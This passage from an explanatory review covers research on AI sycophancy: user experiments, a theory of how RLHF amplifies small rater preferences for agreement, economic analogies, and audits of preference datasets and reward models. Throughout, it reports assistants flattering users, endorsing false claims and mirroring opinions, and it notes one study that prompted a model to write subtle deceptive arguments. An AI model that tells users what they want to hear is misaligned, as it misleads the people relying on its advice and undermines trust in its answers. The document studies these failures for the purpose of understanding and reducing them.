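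People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best. People who chose the challenging one found theirs less easy to talk to, but more often praised the objectivity of its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people didn't choose sycophancy for the quality of its advice. In support of this, those who chose it mentioned useful advice no more often than the other participants did, but they didn't mention it noticeably less often either. In the longer study, people with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful. Users don't seem to feel that they are giving up good advice for comfort. If a developer asked them which chatbot was more helpful, many would probably name the sycophantic one.

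### How ordinary chatbots compare

A chatbot instructed to support the user's views might do so to an extreme that no company would release, so Braeden Hall and William Hart included an ordinary chatbot in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026) describes the design in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings.

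People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Lee gives the direction of these results but not their size.

The similarity between the default and the validating chatbot makes the other experiments more relevant to real products. It also fits with the trouble Ibrahim and colleagues had making a model neutral. Researchers who compare a sycophantic chatbot only with a default one could therefore find little difference and wrongly conclude that users don't care about agreement.

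Hall and Hart reasonably interpret the longer replies as a sign of mental effort, but people can put effort into defending a position as well as examining it. Tomaino would expect people who argue back to end up with more reasons for what they already thought. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and a single conversation can't show whether anyone handled the relationship better afterwards.

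Validation also appealed to people in other experiments. Cheng (2026) found that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model were more eager to keep using it. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports on political conversations in which researchers separated validation from one-sided facts and found that people enjoyed the validation rather than the facts.

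### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Similarity seems to matter less once people know each other well, so the appeal of an agreeable assistant might also fade. The longest experiment so far, the fourth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had twelve conversations with a chatbot, each at least seven turns long, about relationships, work and personal habits, while a control group had no chatbot. The suggested topics involved doubtful plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

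People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than people who used the neutral one, and this feeling grew faster for them over the three weeks. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the growth can't have come from stored information about users. Nothing else the researchers measured after each session grew, and users' mood and certainty stayed level or declined slightly.

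The study also tested whether the chatbot changed how people saw their friends and families. A shorter experiment with 592 people had already suggested that it might. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, participants expected that a person they normally confided in would take more effort to understand them (0.18 standard deviations) and felt less need to discuss the matter further (0.26).

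People normally preferred to take personal problems to those close to them, but after three weeks this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. By then, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations).

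Both effects are small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. The evidence isn't overwhelming either, since the p-values were .034 and .022 after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They detected no effect on time spent with other people, on how understood participants felt by others, or on intellectual humility. Participants also didn't come to rate themselves more favourably against the average person.

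Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop in satisfaction to people comparing their friends with the chatbot. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic one, the gap was only 0.13, and its size statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. If this is right, friends became less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as other humans did. But the experimenters didn't vary the gap directly, so something else may have changed both the gap and satisfaction. They ruled out one alternative in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, where a single sycophantic conversation didn't make users blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral one did.

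The effects might be larger or smaller outside the experiment. Using doubtful plans probably enlarged them, because an assistant has fewer chances to agree harmfully when somebody asks for a recipe. But the experiment lasted only three weeks, and the effects could be larger over a longer period or with assistants that remember their users, as many now do. Even small effects would matter if they applied to hundreds of millions of users. The researchers found no sign that the effects were concentrated in people with few friends, agreeable personalities or an unusual trust in AI.

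### When validation costs trust

Other experiments suggest that a chatbot can agree too much. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about a thousand people descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each with a chatbot's reply. The replies were critical, neutral, affirmative (politely supportive, within limits), sycophantic or hyper-sycophantic (glorifying the user's position). Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness, competence and warmth after each reply.

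Ratings of trust and competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for the sycophantic ones. The fall was clearest in conflicts at work. Ratings of warmth peaked at the affirmative level in most situations, but in private relationship conflicts they rose again for the most extravagant replies. Someone quarrelling with a partner may take even absurdly strong support as kindness.

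If approval peaks at moderate validation, an assistant trained on approval should stop well short of grovelling. It could still lean politely towards every user, because the peak is some way above criticism. The higher levels of validation also included both siding with the user and effusive praise, so readers may have objected only to the praise.

Rehani and colleagues' scale measures uncritical agreement and obsequiousness separately. In two of their studies, readers who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −.26 and −.34) and were less willing to use it (−.18 and −.23). Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with either. These are correlations, and people who already dislike a chatbot may be more likely to rate it as obsequious. Still, they suggest that flattery causes the downward half of the inverted U, and that agreement without flattery does not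 reduce trust or willingness to use the chatbot.

Friendliness may also affect how people interpret agreement. *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, which Sun and Wang presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2026, found that agreeing with the user lowered trust in an already friendly chatbot because it made the chatbot seem less genuine. Agreement raised trust in a less friendly chatbot, which can seem to have thought about the question when it agrees.

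Whether participants took part in the conversation may also matter. In the experiments by Yu and Rau and by Rehani and colleagues, people judged a chatbot's replies to somebody else. In those by Eder and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues, they had talked to the chatbot themselves, and agreement raised their ratings. Gordon's meta-analysis of ingratiation between humans found the same difference between onlookers and targets. The experiments also differ in topic and in how strongly the chatbots agreed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A good test would ask users to rate their own conversations and outside readers to rate the same ones.

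### Users who think badly of themselves

Self-verification theory predicts that users with a low opinion of themselves will prefer an assistant that shares that opinion. None of the experiments here tested this, because none offered people with negative self-views a choice between praise and confirmation of those views.

Eder and colleagues come closest to measuring a self-view, since introversion scores rest on how people describe themselves. But their introvert model behaved like an introvert without telling participants that they were introverts too, and people don't necessarily think badly of themselves for being quiet. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how favourably people rated themselves, but only to see whether the chatbot changed those ratings.

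The sycophantic chatbot also had instructions both to agree with users and to support them, which conflict when users think badly of themselves. Participants felt that it recognised their strengths, so it probably tended towards reassurance. The 54.6% who chose it may include people who think badly of themselves but liked the reassurance, and the other 45.4% may include some who didn't believe the reassurance.

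The reasons people gave don't establish whether self-verification explains their preference. Self-verification would predict that they feel understood, but people who think well of themselves can also feel understood when someone compliments them.

### From first impressions to lasting use

A high rating after five minutes doesn't show that someone will use the chatbot again next month. Eder and colleagues did record some behaviour, finding that people who supported a motion exchanged more messages with a model that supported it too, but the conversations lasted five minutes at most. Hall and Hart asked people whether they would use the chatbot again, though they could say yes and never return. The participants who chose between three chatbots had exchanged three messages with each, and they didn't have to keep using the one they chose.

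Even the three-week study didn't measure voluntary use, because the researchers assigned the chatbots and paid people to talk to them, with a $10 bonus for completing every session. About 84% of those assigned a chatbot finished all twelve sessions, and drop-out didn't differ detectably between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. Disagreement evidently wasn't unpleasant enough to make people give up the money, but we can't infer much from this about which assistant they would choose without payment. Only records of unpaid use can show whether agreement keeps people coming back. Three weeks may also be too short for an assistant's errors to cause trouble, since someone whose chatbot praised a bad business plan may be happy with it until the money runs out.

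The limitation is much less serious for preference data, which largely consist of first impressions. Contractors who compare two answers, and visitors to Chatbot Arena who vote on them, make the same kind of quick choice as the participants in these experiments. Even if people grew tired of being agreed with after six months, a reward model trained on these choices would still give agreement a high score.

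## Theory: how optimisation enlarges a small preference for agreement

The people in these experiments often had only a slight preference for agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, and they work out when it will. Developers therefore have little reason to expect that a weak preference for agreement will get lost among everything else raters care about, or that it will make the assistant agree only slightly too often.

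### From choices to scores

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects it. 55% of them choose the agreeing answer. The reward model has to find scores that predict these choices, using the formula from the first section, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Solving it for the difference between the two scores gives

reward gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

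Only the gap matters, so we can set the score of the correcting answer to 0 and that of the agreeing answer to 0.20.

Real models can agree or disagree in many ways, some better written than others, so Shapira and colleagues consider every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer. For each pair, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, as above. They call the average of these log-odds the mixed-pair bias. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, this bias equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting.

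Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues show that even then, the reward model will favour agreement on average if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, for example, their theorem guarantees this for a bias of 0.20 if the average error is at most 1.8 percentage points. It may also hold for larger errors.

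### From scores to behaviour

The next step is to train the model to score highly without letting it drift too far from where it started. In the standard version of RLHF, training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

The second term is the penalty for drifting, and β measures optimisation pressure. A large β means a weak penalty. At the optimum, the reward for a response minus its own share of the penalty, ln(new/old)/β, must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Rearranging this condition gives

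new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore reweights the answers that the starting model already gives, and the weights grow exponentially with reward.

In the example, the odds of agreeing get multiplied by e^(0.20β), which is the same as (55/45)^β. The raters' small preference compounds like interest:

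| Optimisation pressure β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 54% | 3% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 36% |

These values of β are plausible. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models with penalties that correspond to β of 1, 2 and 10 on this scale. They also point out that with no penalty, even a 51 to 49 split among raters leads the model to give the majority's answer every time.

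A model that reproduced the raters' preferences would choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that standard RLHF does this only if β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give any possible response. They propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which makes the model match the raters' proportions. That would prevent the climb to 76%, but it wouldn't make the model accurate. With only two possible answers, a model that began by endorsing the false claim 30% of the time would end up endorsing it 55% of the time, because the raters chose it that often.

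Best-of-N works differently because it uses only the ranking of the answers. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correcting one, the selected answer would agree unless all N drafts corrected the user. With four drafts from a model that agrees 30% of the time, the selected answer would agree 76% of the time. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so a small gap in their averages has a much weaker effect.

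### What makes agreement rise

Shapira and colleagues' central theorem doesn't require two tidy scores. It covers any feature of an answer that one can measure, and for agreement it says

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(β × reward)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement rises if agreeing answers tend to have larger exponential weights, and falls if they tend to have smaller ones. When each answer either agrees or doesn't, the formula becomes

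change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, while m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of the agreeing and the correct answers. For a starting rate of 30% at β = 5, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.73 − 1) / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, as in the table.

The factor p(1 − p) explains why the model that started at 1% moved so little. It is largest when the model is equally likely to give either answer and close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same one. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model is largely protected from this shift if it stays confident in its knowledge whatever the user thinks. An assistant is therefore likely to give way more readily on whether to leave a job than on whether the Earth is flat.

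This protection is limited. A rise from 1% to 7% is small in percentage points, but it means the model endorses a false claim seven times as often. If a developer trains with β = 5 and then starts a second round from the resulting model, with the same reward and β, the effect is the same as one round at β = 10. Several rounds can therefore make a model endorse false claims much more often, even if the first round had little effect.

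The same arithmetic can also reduce sycophancy. If 55% of raters preferred the correction, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree only about 5% of the time at β = 10. Optimisation enlarges whichever preference the reward contains, and Shapira and colleagues found a gap in favour of agreement for only a minority of prompts in the public reward models they measured. Developers can also add other rewards. In the original example, a bonus of more than 0.20 for being correct would reverse the gap, though this only helps where somebody can check the answer.

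### Rare answers with extreme scores

The table assumes that all agreeing answers have the same reward and that all correcting answers share a lower one. The figures also hold if rewards vary within each group, as long as they vary in the same way in both. But if one group has more extreme rewards than the other, the prediction can fail badly.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind. As a numerical illustration, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 out of 100 correcting answers score 0 and the hundredth is so tactful and well explained that it scores 3. Agreeing answers have a much higher average score, and gentle optimisation raises their share from 30% to 49% at β = 1. But at higher β, the exponential weights favour the rare excellent correction more, so the share of agreeing answers falls to 39% at β = 2 and about 10% at β = 3. The reverse can also happen if a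 few agreeing answers are exceptionally appealing.

A reward model can also score agreement lower than correction on average even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose that 95% of agreeing answers each beat the correction in 60% of comparisons, while the other 5% are so offensive that they win only 1 comparison in 10,000. Agreement then wins about 57% of comparisons, but the offensive answers receive such low rewards that its average reward falls below that of correction. But once β exceeds about 0.04 in this example, training mostly discards the offensive answers and keeps the ordinary agreeing ones, so agreement still increases.

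Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data and make mistakes, which training can exploit in ways unrelated to what raters like. The percentages in the table are therefore poor forecasts for any actual assistant. The direction of the effect under moderate pressure is more trustworthy, if one has measured the reward gap and checked for extreme scores.

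### Why this produces a mirror

The mathematics so far would apply equally to raters who like long answers or left-wing ones. Mirroring requires a preference that depends on the prompt. Suppose a model is initially as likely to favour remote work as to oppose it, whichever of the two managers from the first section asks. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 to 45 in both conversations, the reward model gives the case for remote work an extra 0.20 with the first manager and the case against it an extra 0.20 with the second. At β = 10, the model says that remote work is more productive 88% of the time to the first manager and 12% of the time to the second. Its score on Bhalla and Gligorić's scale for the flip test has risen from 0 to about 0.87.

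If the raters favoured remote work 55 to 45 whoever was asking, the model would recommend it to both managers 88% of the time. That slant would be strong, but it would score 0 on the flip test.

Shapira and colleagues make the same point about the data. The bias can favour agreement with people on both sides of an issue, so a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each side can still train the reward model to reward agreement. Balancing the opinions in a dataset is a sensible remedy for a slant towards one side, but it doesn't remove the bias towards agreement.

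The theorem can't settle whether assistants will mirror users' self-image in the same way as their opinions. Optimisation will enlarge either a preference for praise or a preference for having one's low opinion of oneself confirmed, so the outcome depends on which the raters have.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

Raters may favour an answer that agrees with the user because they find it kinder to the user, even when they think the user is wrong. They may also favour answers that match their own beliefs, which the user happens to share. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if this second reason matters much, the bias will be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers.

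Suppose raters choose the answer that matches their own opinion 60% of the time, on an issue that divides the population evenly. When they rate other people's conversations, half of them share the user's view and half oppose it. The answer that agrees with the user wins 60% of the time with the first half and 40% with the second, or 50% overall, so the ratings show no preference for agreement. When the same people rate answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time, so the same bias now produces mirroring.

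On an issue where 80% of people hold one view, independent raters would choose the majority's answer 56% of the time, regardless of who asked the question. Having them rate conversations instead of users would therefore replace mirroring with a slant towards popular opinion, which is not obviously better for a user whose belief is unpopular but correct.

If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, votes on Chatbot Arena and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users should reward agreement more than the judgements of contractors who read other people's prompts. Gordon's finding that the targets of flattery judge it more kindly than onlookers do is consistent with this, but Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture. Comparing existing datasets of the two kinds would be a weak test, since they also differ in who takes part and what they ask about. A better test would have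 each conversation rated by both the user who wrote the prompts and a stranger.

### Employees who agree with the boss

Economists studied a version of this problem decades before developers trained assistants on human preferences. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective judgement. This incentive comes from the firm's need to make people work, and it arises even if nobody enjoys flattery.

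*Why Yes Men*, an economics post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic mechanism. A boss wants to know a number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and has a rough estimate. An employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. This encourages work, because a careful estimate will usually be closer to the boss's than a careless one. But it also rewards the employee for finding out what the boss thinks. An employee who knew the boss's estimate exactly could repeat it, and any research would be wasted effort.

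Raters who can't check an answer are in the boss's position, and the prompt often reveals the user's estimate. Overcoming Bias notes that a boss in this model should hide their opinion until the last moment. It criticises the model because real bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions plain, and suggests that they do so to display dominance or to impress their own superiors with how well the team agrees. Users of assistants have a more ordinary reason, since it is hard to ask for advice about a decision without revealing which way one is leaning.

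Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can induce a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, subjective evaluation makes conformity likely under ordinary contracts, but not inevitable. Simply rewarding whichever answer a rater likes is closer to the contract Prendergast had in mind than to an optimal one.

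### Newspapers that confirm what readers expect

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that even people who only want the truth are not safe from this effect. The readers in its model are perfectly rational and get no pleasure from agreement, but they can't tell directly which news outlets are reliable, so they judge them by whether their reports are plausible.

Suppose a reader thinks it 70% likely that a tax cut boosted growth. An expert outlet is always right about such questions, and an ordinary one is right 80% of the time. The reader expects an expert to report a boost 70% of the time, but an honest ordinary outlet to do so only 62% of the time, because more of its mistakes will be missed boosts than false reports of one. If the reader starts out thinking the outlet is 50% likely to be expert, a report of a boost should raise that probability to 53%, and a report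 of no boost should lower it to 44%. Both updates are sound, so a rater who takes agreement as a sign of competence isn't necessarily being careless.

An ordinary outlet that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to suppress unwelcome findings. When readers never learn the truth, Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula implies that the outlet would misreport about 21% of unwelcome findings. At that rate, it reports a boost exactly as often as an expert would, and agreeing with the reader no longer improves its reputation. Everyone, including the outlet, may be worse off, since readers would pay more for honest news.

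In this model, an outlet reports honestly if readers are likely enough to find out later what really happened, because a false report is then too risky. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of weather forecasters: when they predict a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. They also looked at the football predictions of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000 and found no general favouritism towards the two New York teams, although local readers would presumably have liked it.

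By the same reasoning, users should see less mirroring when they ask for code that they will run immediately than when they ask who was to blame for a divorce. However, approval can only depend on whether an answer was right if people find that out before they judge it. A rater who picks between two answers immediately may never hear how the advice turned out. Return visits come late enough to reflect some of the consequences, though users may never trace a bad outcome back to the advice.

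Competition also helps in the model, because rival outlets can expose a false report. But when readers hold opposing views, the market can split, with one outlet slanting its news left for one group and another slanting right for the other. An outlet whose readers are evenly divided has to report honestly, because it prints the same story for everyone, and any report that improves its reputation with one half damages it with the other. An assistant answers each user separately and in private, so even if its users are evenly divided, it can give each one the slant that a newspaper would give to like-minded readers.

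### Could comparing answers reward honesty?

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about training by comparison. In its model, a judge compares answers from two chatbots, one that knows the truth and one that has no information, and tries to pick the informed one. The judge knows only enough to rule out some answers as impossible. If only one of the two answers is possible, the judge picks the chatbot that gave it. If both are possible, the judge can't tell which chatbot is informed.

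The outcome then depends on how the judge breaks the tie. If the judge tosses a coin, the uninformed chatbot benefits from giving middling answers, because these are least likely to contradict what the judge knows. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a form of sycophancy. If the judge instead favours the more extreme answer, meaning the one that seemed less likely beforehand, the uninformed chatbot does no better with safe answers than with surprising ones, and the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth. With this rule, the judge picks the informed chatbot two times out of three even when the judge's own information is as vague as the basic model allows, and no other selection rule does better.

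Pandering by the uninformed chatbot can return when correct answers cluster tightly around what people expect, or when one chatbot starts with a better reputation. It also returns when the judge's knowledge makes some answers more plausible than others without ruling any out, as is usual on contested questions. The informed chatbot still tells the truth in all these cases. But the proof shows only that this equilibrium could exist, not that training would find it. The equilibrium also requires raters to favour the less expected answer whenever they are unsure, which is the opposite of what raters do if they settle their doubts in favour of the answer that agrees with the user.

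## What preference data and reward models reward

If raters prefer agreement even slightly, training can enlarge that preference. Researchers have looked for it in the choices recorded in preference data, and have tested how reward models score answers that agree with a mistaken user. Both methods found some reward for agreement. In the preference data, the reward is small on average and much of it goes to justified agreement, but it is far stronger in some kinds of conversation than in others.

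### Agreement in people's choices

The founding study is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, funnier, more polite or closer to the user's views. A feature φ counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. They then estimated a weight α for each feature:

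P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the reward model's formula with a weighted checklist in place of the two scores. The regression was Bayesian and started from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

The checklist of 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the features capture most of what is predictable about these raters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. It stayed near the top when the team left out a sixth of the data at a time or hid one of the other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No feature changed the odds by much, and an answer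 ahead on one feature and level on the rest would win at most about 56% of the time.

The high rank of agreement should be discounted somewhat. The measure combines two questions, one about the user's stated views and one about their implied views, because the regression couldn't reliably separate their effects. Both questions also covered preferences, so a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian would count as matching the user. Finally, the regression shows that raters like agreement when answers are equally truthful, which doesn't establish that they choose agreement over truth.

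Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement in a larger audit, published in October 2026. They sampled three datasets and kept the 41,783 examples in which the user made at least one claim. A language model rated each claim's validity and placed each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The main measure is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

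That gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators in five countries. The audit calls the signal weak, which is consistent with an earlier comparison of four datasets for the ELEPHANT benchmark. But the gaps look small partly because many comparisons were ties: 40% in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. A tie doesn't show whether people prefer agreement. Among the remaining pairs, the more validating answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. By the formula in the previous section, even 55% can be enough for a strong effect.

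The 59% shouldn't go straight into that formula, because the more validating answer may also have been clearer or more complete. The audit, unlike the regression, doesn't adjust for such differences.

### Deserved and undeserved agreement

The gap varies a good deal with the kind of claim the user made:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
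| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for validation concerns users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often answers wrongly agreed with the user and how often they wrongly disagreed. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer alone wrongly agreed in 8.8% of comparisons, and the rejected answer alone did so in 6.4%. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and practically equal in Community Alignment. Wrongly disagreeing was more common in rejected answers. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer alone did so in 2.2% of comparisons, and the rejected answer alone in 6.3%. The other two datasets leaned in the same direction. Raters therefore seem to dislike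 being contradicted when they are right at least as much as they like being agreed with when they are wrong.

That is reassuring about the raters but less so about the reward model, which is trained on their choices without any label for whether the user was right. If most users in a dataset make correct claims, "agree with the user" predicts the choices almost as well as "agree with the user when the user is right". The first rule is also easier to learn because it requires no knowledge of the subject. According to the audit, raters can reward validation for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward.

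The user's manner also made a difference. In Chatbot Arena, the gap in validation between preferred and rejected answers to valid claims was 21.8 points when users were defensive or plainly wanted support, compared with 13.4 when they invited criticism. When users who invited criticism made an invalid claim, the preferred answers were slightly less validating than the rejected ones (−3.5). Users seem to have preferred the kind of answer they asked for. However, a model trained on such votes could learn to agree most readily with the users who are least willing to hear that they are wrong.

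The gap did not change consistently with how much was at stake for the user. From low to high stakes, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

All these figures depend on a language model's noisy judgement of what counts as validation. When two other models graded the same answers, any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more validating, or that both were equally so, only 54% to 61% of the time. Each grader still found a positive gap in every dataset, of 7 to 11 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. Random grading errors would shrink a real gap, so the true preference may be larger than the table shows. Errors that all the graders share, such as mistaking a friendly tone for agreement, could bias the result in either direction.

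### Who was rating

The datasets differ most strikingly on moral and interpersonal claims that don't hold up. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it.

A likely reason is that a Chatbot Arena voter is usually the person who made the claim. Someone explaining why their sister deserves to be cut out of the family has a personal interest in the verdict. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only chose as if the request were their own, and their gap was 3.4 points. Community Alignment was built to study how people's values differ. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so almost none of them can have had a personal stake in the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's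 annotators may also have treated the task as a judgement about values, whereas Chatbot Arena voters simply pick the answer they like.

This pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. The gaps for valid factual claims, which are almost identical in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, also support it. Chatbot Arena's voters seem keener on agreement only when they are in the wrong about something personal, not in general.

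But the datasets differ in too many other ways for this to count as a test. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, so the more validating model may just be the better one. Community Alignment's designers deliberately generated candidate answers that differed from one another. Its examples also involve the user's view of themselves more often, at 37% compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena. Chance may also have contributed, because the audit reported any slice with more than 100 comparisons, and with only about 100 comparisons a gap can easily be off by 14 points in either direction.

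Language doesn't explain the small gap in Community Alignment, since its English conversations gave much the same result (+0.7). Nationality might matter. Among annotators in the United States, the gap for invalid factual claims was 10.1 points, about the size of the overall gap in HH-RLHF. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 125 choices, each among four answers, but it is a reason not to conclude that Community Alignment's method has solved the problem.

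The result for users' claims about themselves is harder to interpret. In Community Alignment, annotators preferred less validating answers when these claims were unsupported (−7.7). This could mean that annotators dislike flattery. It could also mean that they like reassurance, since some of these self-views may have been too low, and telling a user that she isn't a hopeless writer counts as challenging her. The published slices don't separate low self-views from inflated ones.

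Raters can evidently like agreement without liking warmth. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like answers sound and found that preferred answers were on average less warm and more socially distant than rejected ones. Greetings were an exception, but within every topic the preferred answers sounded less human.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Preference datasets contain few direct comparisons between a persuasive falsehood and a good correction, so Sharma and colleagues constructed some. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, rated each to be true. For each misconception, they wrote a prompt in which the user states it and asks for comment. They then compared three kinds of answer: a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation,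 and a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the user.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the paragraph agreeing with the user above the one-sentence correction 95% of the time. That correction gave no reasons, so a preference for detail would produce the same result. The explained correction makes for a fairer comparison. The reward model usually scored it above the agreeing paragraph, but at the hardest level it scored the agreeing paragraph higher 45% of the time.

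Human raters showed a similar pattern. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, for 1,330 judgements in all, and they generally preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't written the prompts and presumably didn't hold the misconceptions in them, so they had no opinion of their own to defend. They also weren't allowed to look anything up. Their mistakes suggest that raters can reward agreement even when they don't want to be agreed with, because they can't tell that a well-argued falsehood is false.

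The agreeing paragraphs were unusually hard to beat because the researchers had instructed a model to deceive subtly, generated 4,096 drafts for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. Ordinary assistants don't write like this, so the 45% is closer to a stress test than to an estimate of how often agreement wins in practice. The hardest level also contains claims that are more disputed than false, such as the claim that learning music helps people think. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true.

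### How reward models treat a mistaken user

Companies rarely publish the reward models behind their assistants, but many others are public. Shapira and colleagues tested three, ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, on quiz questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then compared the average scores of the two sets.

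The three reward models scored correction higher than agreement on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That proportion was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when they offered a hesitant guess.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate agreement with the user. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by telling one model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and these instructions can change the tone as well as the verdict. A reward model that gives higher scores to encouraging or confident language would therefore appear to favour agreement. Some of the prompts also don't involve a false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

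More recent reward models have the same weakness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. They kept only questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
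|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
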